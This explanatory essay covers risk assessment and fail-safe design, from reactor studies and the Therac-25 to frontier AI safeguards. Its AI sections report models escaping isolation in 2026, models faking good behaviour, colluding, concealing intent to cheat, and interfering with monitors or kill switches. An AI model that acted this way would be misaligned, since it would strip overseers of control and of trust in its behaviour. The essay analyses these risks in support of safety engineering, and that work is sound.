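The frequency in the last row is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years. Only the first number is a yearly rate. The other two are probabilities. Beginners sometimes multiply two yearly rates, which gives a meaningless result.

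Suppose an overdose would kill one customer in a hundred. Each customer's risk of death is then one in a million a year, on the edge of the broadly acceptable region. But if the plant serves 10,000 people, a single accident would kill 100 of them, and HSE uses separate criteria for accidents with many victims. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year, or 0.2 over twenty years. An owner who values preventing one death at £2 million should be willing to pay at least £400,000 to eliminate the hazard, and considerably more under the gross disproportion rule.

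This calculation assumes that the three failures are independent, which nobody has shown for this plant. The figure for the agent is also unreliable, because a trained model's error rate can change when its inputs do. The operator's figure is questionable too, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew errors.

### The 1975 reactor study

Before engineers had these methods, they asked experts to guess. In 1957 American officials estimated that 3,400 people would die if a reactor lost its coolant and its emergency cooling and containment also failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, polled experts put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but the officials admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

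The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was the first full *probabilistic risk assessment*, an analysis that estimates both how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people for three years. They used event trees to map thousands of paths to an accident. They then used fault trees, with data on pumps, pipes, valves and human errors, to estimate how often each safety system would fail. To estimate the harm, they combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data.

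The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For 100 reactors, it put the chance of an accident that would quickly kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. Its summary conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but said the team was unlikely to have overlooked one that would significantly change the overall risk.

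Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that the commission set up an outside review in 1977. According to the NRC's own history, limited data made the results uncertain, and the summary hid this by presenting its very low probabilities with confidence. The *TMI-2 Reports Summary* records that the reviewers still considered fault and event trees the best available tool, provided that analysts had adequate data.

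In 1979, four years after the study, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared later estimates with the worldwide record up to the Fukushima accident of 2011. They counted three to five damaged cores in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three at Fukushima count as one event. The most pessimistic of the usual estimates, one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, implied only about one. There had also been two to four large releases of radioactivity, where the corresponding estimate implied about 0.1.

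Sornette and colleagues warn that the numbers are too small for broad conclusions, and some arithmetic supports them. If the true rate of core damage were one in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents would still be about 8 to 19 per cent. The releases are harder to attribute to chance, since the probability of two or more is at most 1 per cent. But one of the two was at Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a very different type from the ones these estimates describe. Excluding it leaves only Fukushima, and the probability of at least one such release is 10 to 14 per cent.

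Reactors worldwide had accumulated 20,163 reactor-years by the end of 2024, according to an International Atomic Energy Agency count cited by the website The Primer Desk. With no further core damage, that makes one event in about 4,000 to 6,700 reactor-years, or three to five times the rate in the 1975 study. Rasmussen's team had stated an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, so the estimate was too optimistic but just about within its own margin.

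Sornette and colleagues found a worse mismatch between the predicted and actual sizes of accidents in a database of 99 nuclear incidents from 1952 to 2009, each of which killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The probability that an incident cost at least *S* was roughly proportional to 1/*S*^0.7. Losses at least ten times as large were therefore only about a fifth as common, and a few giant accidents can account for most of the total damage. Risk assessments had predicted that the probability would fall much faster as losses grew, and they underestimated the frequency of billion-dollar accidents about a hundredfold. The rate of incidents fell by roughly 70 per cent after Chernobyl, but the proportion that became very large did not change detectably.

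This comparison is not entirely fair, because the predictions were decades old and the database covered many kinds of nuclear facility. But the explanation is plausible. Analysts usually modelled one reactor at a time, as if it were isolated from its surroundings, whereas the tsunami at Fukushima struck several reactors at once. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which draws on a larger database, reports that studies almost universally find such assessments far too optimistic.

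Sornette and colleagues add that specialists have long regarded the assessments mainly as a way for designers, operators and regulators to discuss safety and find weak points. The assessments are more reliable for this purpose, because an analyst can learn that a particular pump matters more than a particular valve even if the figures for both are several times too low.

### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

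The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that people at NASA disagreed about the risk by a factor of a thousand. Managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

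The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two of those flights ended with the loss of the orbiter and its crew. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39 per cent by the engineers'. Two accidents are too few to establish the true rate, but enough to rule out an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The engineers came close without an elaborate model. Rockets had failed often enough to show that a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would be an extraordinary improvement, and the managers had no evidence of one. Comparing any calculated rate with the record of similar machines is a useful check, although a completely new technology may have nothing similar to compare it with.

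### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader should not simply adopt this number. The report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

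P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million. The total risk is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument.

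The chance that the report is mistaken is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they know that a patient's life may depend on the calculation. Even when the arithmetic is correct, the background theory may be wrong, or the model may leave out something important, as a model of a single reactor leaves out its neighbours.

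If the estimated probability of failure is one in a billion, an unknown mistake in the calculation could mean that the true probability is much higher, but it can be only very slightly lower. For an estimate near the middle of the range, the mistake could just as easily have made the figure too high as too low. Correcting for unknown mistakes also matters only when the estimated probability is very small. The same doubts would barely change an estimate of 10 per cent.

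The argument applies most strongly to physics experiments that people feared might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster with black holes. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low. The physicists may well have been right that the collider was safe, but a reader's confidence should depend on how thoroughly other people have checked the reasoning, not on how small the stated probability is.

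Ord and colleagues' figure of one in a million is the product of two guesses, and different guesses would give a very different answer, so it is not a better estimate to use instead. They suggest finding a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first, so that both would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. The FAA's ban on single failures similarly gives some protection even if the manufacturer has miscalculated the probabilities.

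Even the modest figure for the water plant is sensitive to errors in the analysis. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true rate is one overdose in a hundred years, the overall estimate doubles to about 0.0002 overdoses a year.

### Calculating the risk from AI

Regulators have begun to ask AI developers for similar estimates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for them to model and estimate the largest risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and finds no consensus on what they would be. The paper concentrates on catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some ways people could lose control of AI.

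One approach, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025), resembles an event tree. The analysts choose representative scenarios and estimate how often attackers would try each one, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much damage they would do. They take a baseline from past attacks and then ask experts how far an AI model with a given test score would change each number. A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the expected damage per year. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, using two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. They found that AI increased the risk from every type of attack they modelled, in some cases by making attackers more capable and in others by letting them attack more often or letting less skilled people take part.

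Jackson and colleagues have also proposed a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Such a network can show that an attacker who succeeds at one step will probably succeed at the next. But a yes-or-no event that depends on ten others requires 1,024 separate probabilities, and nobody has the data to estimate that many.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) aims for a broader assessment. Assessors start with a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms. They record their assumptions and report broad risk levels, which suit the quality of the evidence better than a precise figure.

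All these methods draw on tests of AI models, records of past incidents and the judgement of experts. Tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, but not how often anyone will use it that way. Incident records are incomplete and rarely include what part AI played. Experts therefore have to estimate the probability of harm from test scores, which is the most important step. Few people know enough about both AI and, for example, biological weapons to do this well.

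Some researchers have used language models in place of the experts. The models' estimates can correlate closely with human estimates, but that does not show they are accurate, because the human estimates may be wrong. The method is also somewhat circular, because it uses AI models to help judge how dangerous AI models are.

Most current models also assume their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the attacker succeeds about 3 per cent of the time if the steps are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if one underlying skill decides all five.

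The hardest part is checking the answer. Reactor analysts had to wait decades for a handful of accidents, and the AI catastrophes being modeled have not happened. Researchers can check parts of a calculation, for instance by measuring in a trial how much an AI model helps novice hackers. They can also vary each input to see how much the result changes. Neither method shows that the list of scenarios is complete, and workshop participants thought many of the estimates were lower bounds.

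### Whether to publish the numbers

Supporters of publishing such estimates can point to decisions that someone has to make anyway. California's law on frontier AI, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A developer can hardly compare safeguards against such a risk without some idea of how likely it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that imprecise and contested probabilities from experts are normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to using them when a choice cannot be avoided. A published calculation also lets outsiders see which assumption they disagree with. Even when two models give very different estimates of the expected damage, the same safeguard may reduce it most in both.

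The argument against calculating failure rates is that the result can look more reliable than the guesses behind it. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail may give a false sense of accuracy, and that some conclusions change greatly as the inputs vary within their plausible range. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer low estimates. A detailed scenario could help an attacker, so workshop participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies.

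*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* is frank about the weaknesses of the models it discusses, and more credible because several of its contributors built them. On this evidence, the estimates are good enough to help developers choose between safeguards, but too weak to show that an AI model is safe to release. Publishing them seems better than keeping them private, provided that each is given as a range, with its assumptions and a list of the scenarios that nobody modelled. Readers may still overlook the ranges. The summary of the 1975 reactor study included error margins, but most of its readers probably remembered the comparison with meteorites instead.

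## Designing systems that stay safe when parts fail

Once engineers have found a hazard and estimated how often it will arise, their best option is to remove it. If they cannot, they try to make the system fail to a safe state, then to contain the harm, then to add more safeguards, and they rely on warnings only as a last resort. The American defence standard MIL-STD-882E uses a similar ranking. The higher-ranked options depend on fewer things going right. For example, removing a toxic chemical from a site eliminates the risk that it will poison someone there, whereas a warning works only if somebody notices it, understands it and has time to act.

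### Removing the hazard

The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz said that "what you don't have can't leak" and urged companies to store less of a dangerous substance or replace it with a safer one.

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, but engineers can design a reactor that doesn't need pumps to remove it. On 3 April 1986, engineers at the Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho switched off the main cooling pumps with the reactor at full power and its automatic shutdown disabled. The core heated up and its metal parts expanded, which let more neutrons escape, so the chain reaction died down without operator action. The liquid sodium coolant kept circulating because hot sodium rises and cooler sodium sinks. The reactor was not damaged. At Fukushima in 2011, by contrast, cooling depended on electricity, and the tsunami flooded the generators.

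This kind of cooling, which engineers call *passive*, removes one way for the core to overheat but leaves the radioactive material in place. The design can also create new hazards, since sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give a similar example in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*: engineers who add fire suppression to an aircraft's electronics bay must then consider what happens if that system fails.

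The water plant's owners could install a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed. No command from the agent could then overdose the water, provided the chemical was at its normal strength. But the pump would lack the spare capacity the plant needs when floodwater arrives.

### Failing to a safe state

An *interlock* stops a machine from doing something unless a condition holds. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when the door opens, even if the timer is still running.

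The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, showed the danger of removing hardware interlocks. It treated patients either with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the target was not in place. Earlier models had hardware interlocks as well as software. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the designers of the Therac-25 removed many of these interlocks and relied almost entirely on software for safe operation.

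In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) count six massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 that caused deaths and serious injuries. In two of them, at a hospital in Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within seconds. The software had already begun to set up the machine and did not register the correction. The patients received around a hundred times the intended dose.

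The older Therac-20 had a related software defect. BTW Media reports that the defect could trip fuses or breakers, but that independent circuits prevented the beam from switching on. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 were not identical, but accident records seldom offer such a close comparison.

The manufacturer later added a circuit to the Therac-25 that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults. Because the circuit responds to the radiation itself, it can stop an overdose even if nobody has found the fault that caused it. Manufacturers have not fully learned this lesson. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written decades later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups they still install.

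### Containing the harm

A containment barrier is needed only after something else has gone wrong, so it can decay for years without anyone noticing. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle in Surrey, England, a few miles from a site in Pirbright where a publicly funded research institute and the vaccine company Merial both worked with the virus. Laboratories kept the outbreak strain, but it had not circulated among animals for decades.

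Merial, a vaccine maker at Pirbright in England, grew foot-and-mouth virus in thousands of litres of liquid. It treated its waste water with acid, but this did not reliably kill all the virus. The water then went down a drain to a second treatment plant. The drain was therefore part of the containment, but it had cracks, unsealed manholes and tree roots growing into it. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive concluded that contaminated water had probably leaked into the soil, and that lorries from building work on the site had then carried the mud past the first of the eight farms infected in the 2007 outbreak. The organisations involved had known that the drains needed work but had not agreed who would pay for it.

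The water plant could contain an overdose by holding treated water in a tank until someone has tested a sample. This would protect customers if the agent or the operator made a mistake or the limiter failed, but the plant would need a tank that holds several hours' supply.

### Redundancy and common causes

When one safeguard isn't enough, engineers usually add another. *Redundancy* means having more than one part that can do the same job. *Diversity* means making those parts different, for example by using two types of sensor. *Defence in depth* means placing several safeguards in series, so that harm occurs only if they all fail.

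Redundancy looks very effective when engineers multiply the probabilities. The event tree for the water plant gave 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 overdoses a year, assuming that the agent, the limiter and the operator fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several safeguards counted as separate. The plant's single sensor is an obvious possible source of such a failure.

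Suppose 5 per cent of the dangerous commands come from a low sensor reading. These commands occur 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 times a year, and every one leads to an overdose because the limiter and the operator rely on the same low reading. The remaining commands contribute 0.095 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000095 overdoses a year. The total is about 0.0051 a year, about 50 times the estimate that assumes independent failures.

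Now suppose the owners install a second sensor of another type that feeds only the limiter. When the first sensor reads low, the operator still misses the problem, but the limiter fails only 1 time in 100. These cases now contribute 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, and the total falls to about 0.00015. The table compares this with two other possible changes.

| Design | Overdoses a year | Roughly once in |
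|---|---|---|
| All failures independent (the original estimate) | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| One shared sensor | 0.0051 | 200 years |
| One shared sensor, limiter ten times as reliable | 0.0050 | 200 years |
| Second sensor of the same type, which deposits foul half the time that they foul the first | 0.0026 | 380 years |
| Second sensor of another type | 0.00015 | 6,900 years |

A much better limiter barely lowers the rate, and a second sensor of the same type only halves it. The figure in the last row holds only if nothing disables both types of sensor at once, which the owners would need to check. For example, a single technician could disable both by calibrating them with the wrong solution.

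Engineers often can't list every shared cause, so they allow for them with a *beta factor*. If *Q* is the probability that one device fails when needed, and β is the share of its failures that would also disable its twin, then:

P(both fail) = β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. If two limiters each fail 1 time in 100 and β is 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. Multiplying the two failure rates would give 0.0001. A third limiter of the same kind would barely help, because the shared term stays at 0.001 regardless of the number of limiters.

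Engineers take β from checklists or operating records, and values between 1 and 10 per cent are common for hardware. They choose a higher value if the devices sit in the same cabinet or the same people maintain them. The formula is a useful correction, but it does not replace examining the design. If both limiters read the plant's only sensor, low readings from it will cause 0.005 overdoses a year, whatever value of β the engineers chose for the electronics.

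Even physical parts installed in triplicate can fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### Programs written separately

Identical copies of a program make the same mistakes, so some engineers use *N-version programming* instead. Several people write the program separately from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Supporters of this method assumed that separate programmers would make unrelated mistakes.

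In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

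Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with the 127 times expected if their failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson had suspected that failures would coincide, because some parts of a problem are harder than others and people tend to make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

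Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment used students and one small problem, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. It shows that nobody should simply multiply the versions' failure rates, not that several versions are worse than one. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

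In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five companies. The agents wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification, in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number that independence would predict:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
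|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs made fewer errors than the students' but were no more independent of one another. The observed counts were almost the same in all three languages, which suggests that the same few hundred inputs caused programs to fail in each. Using agents from different companies and changing the language produced less diversity than hoped.

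Diversity is more dependable when the system has a safe state and the programs don't have to vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system near Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. The Airbus A310 compared two programs that controlled its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed, because the crew could land without it. Such a design handles any mistake that only one program makes, without working out which program is right, but it misses mistakes that both programs share.

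### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too high, but it used only one sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated MCAS repeatedly soon after take-off. The pilots lost control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

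The ban on catastrophic single failures should have ruled out this design. But Boeing's analysts had classed an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, partly because they expected pilots to recognise and correct it within seconds, so the ban did not apply. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the crashes as a typical, though egregious, failure to write the right safety requirements. They attribute all recent accidents involving modern aircraft systems to mistakes of this kind, and none to errors in checking the software against its requirements.

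In Boeing's corrected design, MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and switches off if they disagree. As on the A310, nobody has to know which reading is wrong, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

### Warning people

Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The Therac-25 did display a warning during one of the Texas overdoses, but the manual did not explain the message, "Malfunction 54". The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed a key to continue, and the patient received a second dose.

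Warnings can help if they give people information they would otherwise lack. The alarm already proposed for the water plant would do this by comparing the sensor's reading with how much chemical the pump uses. A second screen showing the same reading would add no information. But designers often count on a person to rescue the system just when the evidence is confusing and time is short.

### Layers of protection around frontier AI

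AI companies have adopted the language of defence in depth. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking measures "to create safety through redundancy". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out four layers. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing isolates the model by limiting the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring checks for unusual behaviour so that someone can intervene.

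*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes how OpenAI's mix of safeguards changes over a model's life. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. When employees start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, blocking and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates accounts that may be misusing the model. The company tightened its requirements after models escaped their isolation in July 2026.

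Several of OpenAI's safeguards resemble practice in older industries. Its research models run inside three nested barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI designed its network controls so that one compromised program or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet, which is close to the FAA's rule on single failures. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The mechanism works on the computers that run the model, so it does not depend on each researcher writing a stop function. Output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable, just as a railway signal turns red when its electronics fail.

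These measures partly address a criticism by Bloomfield and Rushby, who examined company and government frameworks for AI safety and found no mention of diversity, defence in depth or independent guards. The frameworks relied on weak forms of testing and on adjustments to the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

### Whether the AI layers fail together

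*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the protection gained by combining safety techniques depends heavily on how independent their failures are. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, all ten fail together once in ten billion times when their failures are independent, but one time in ten when their failures are perfectly correlated, so nine of the techniques add no protection in that case.

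Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them. Five of the techniques are fairly compatible with how companies now build models, or might become so:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely.
- AI feedback: another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
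- Debate: two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and alter them.

The table gives Dung and Mai's judgement of which conditions could defeat each one.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
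| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models collude with each other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task spreads bad behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

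The three cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses, largely because they use the same training process. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. The seventh condition is that a company won't accept a technique's "safety tax", Dung and Mai's term for its cost or loss of performance. This condition mainly affects the two techniques missing from the table, Scientist AI and iterated amplification. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for AI models to solve.

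The analysis is a good start, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. The entries in its table are judgements rather than measurements, and two techniques that share a weakness won't necessarily fail at the same time. Dung and Mai also suggest in the text that iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as safe from both.

More importantly, all seven techniques belong to OpenAI's alignment layer. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, which they expect to add something different. A network barrier works differently from a training method and can hold even if training fails completely. So their results do not show that all four of OpenAI's layers would fail together.

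There are still reasons to expect some overlap. A model that is very good at hacking may be able to both escape its sandbox and interfere with the monitor. Monitoring also depends partly on alignment. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if its reasoning states when it intends to cheat, so training that taught the model to conceal such intentions would weaken both layers. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The 2026 programming experiment suggests that even models from different companies may overlook the same things, although writing a radar program is very different from monitoring an agent.

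Nobody has published a beta factor for these layers, but a company could begin to estimate one. OpenAI already has groups of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment. OpenAI could compare how often the monitor misses the successful attempts with how often the monitor misses attacks in general. This would give some evidence of whether the two layers fail together. The results would apply only to the models and attacks tested.

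### Runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance* lets engineers use a complex controller that they cannot fully check. They add a monitor and a much simpler backup controller, both of which they check thoroughly. The complex controller runs the system as long as the system stays within safe limits. If the system is about to exceed those limits, the monitor switches control to the backup.

The US Air Force uses this arrangement on F-16 fighters, where the complex controller is the pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, a computer rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. The computer needs data on the terrain and the aircraft's path, but not on whether the pilot has fainted or is looking at the wrong instrument.

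Bloomfield and Rushby explain why the monitor can be simple. Nuclear engineers protect a reactor by measuring a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without tracking every detail of the core. A monitor at the water plant could likewise measure the concentration of the chemical, and its designers would not need to know how the agent makes decisions. This is a major advantage when the agent is a trained model.

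The monitor must act while the backup can still prevent harm. With a known delay and a known maximum rate of change, the latest safe switching point is:

switching point = safe limit − (fastest rise × total delay)

Suppose the safe limit is 5 milligrams per litre and the concentration can rise by at most 0.1 milligrams per litre each minute. If the reading is ten minutes old and the backup takes two minutes to have an effect, the concentration could rise 1.2 milligrams per litre above the reading. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup when the reading reaches 3.8 milligrams per litre. The backup could dose the water in fixed proportion to its flow, which would still treat the water, though less efficiently than the agent does.

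Because of the margin, small fluctuations will often trigger the backup if the plant normally runs at 3.5 milligrams, and the owners will be tempted to raise the threshold. The monitor also needs its own sensor, for the reasons already given. A protective function that can overrule the main controller can itself be a hazard. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle more safely, but it overpowered the pilots because of one false reading.

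### When there is no safe fallback

Runtime assurance requires a boundary that a monitor can measure and a backup that can keep the system inside it. An AI agent that runs a pump can have both. It is much harder to say which measurements would show that a general-purpose agent is still safe while it writes software, negotiates a contract or advises a patient. Each action may look harmless on its own, and the harm may be impossible to undo by the time it can be measured.

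For most AI models, the fallback is to stop. This works well in research, where little depends on the next output. Once hospitals or power companies rely on a model, stopping it may itself cause harm, much as a limiter that stops a dosing pump can leave water undertreated. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Designers can reduce the problem by having the agent work in small, reversible steps and by keeping an older system ready to take over.

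Stopping a model also requires that people can still reach it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building emergency shutdowns as a possible last line of defence, but researchers do not yet know whether they would work on a system designed to evade human control. If a model might look for a way around a safeguard, as a worn relay would not, the more dependable measures are those near the top of the engineers' list, such as never giving the model the password to the dosing pump.

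## What testing and mathematical proof can show

Engineers have two main ways to check that a finished system behaves as they intended. They can run it many times and count the failures, though these tests cover only a sample of the situations the system will meet. They can also prove mathematically that it never does certain things. Such a proof can cover every situation, but it applies to a mathematical description of the system rather than to the real system.

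### A clean record and the rule of three

An AI agent completes *n* test tasks without a failure. If each task has the same unknown chance *p* of failing, and the tasks are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester can rule out any value of *p* that would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The boundary is where:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

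Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate after *n* clean trials is no higher than about 3/*n*.

An agent that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. A popular agent might handle a million tasks in a day, and at that rate it would fail about 300 of them.

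If a continuously running system goes *t* hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*t* per hour. To show that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, they would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A single failure during the test would raise the bound to about 4.7/*t*, so the test would have to run more than 50% longer to meet the same target.

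### Why better testing does not reach one in a billion

In 1993 two pairs of researchers explained why cleverer testing would not solve this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system, and with ten the average wait is 114,000 years.

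Programmers usually repair a program as they test it. *Reliability growth models* use the times between failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli applied one of these models to six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the model stayed accurate until the programs reached the target reliability, the last bug that programmers needed to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

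*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in the failure records of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

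Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the target in about 1.3 years. The water plant's agent makes a decision every minute, so testing it at the same speed would take 1,900 years. Someone must also judge whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

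### How far earlier evidence can shorten the test

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as test results arrive. They first considered an assessor with no prior opinion, although testers seldom start from complete ignorance. After *t* hours without a failure, this assessor should put the chance of another *s* failure-free hours at *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the system has only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the assessor can be 95 per cent sure of only the next 53.

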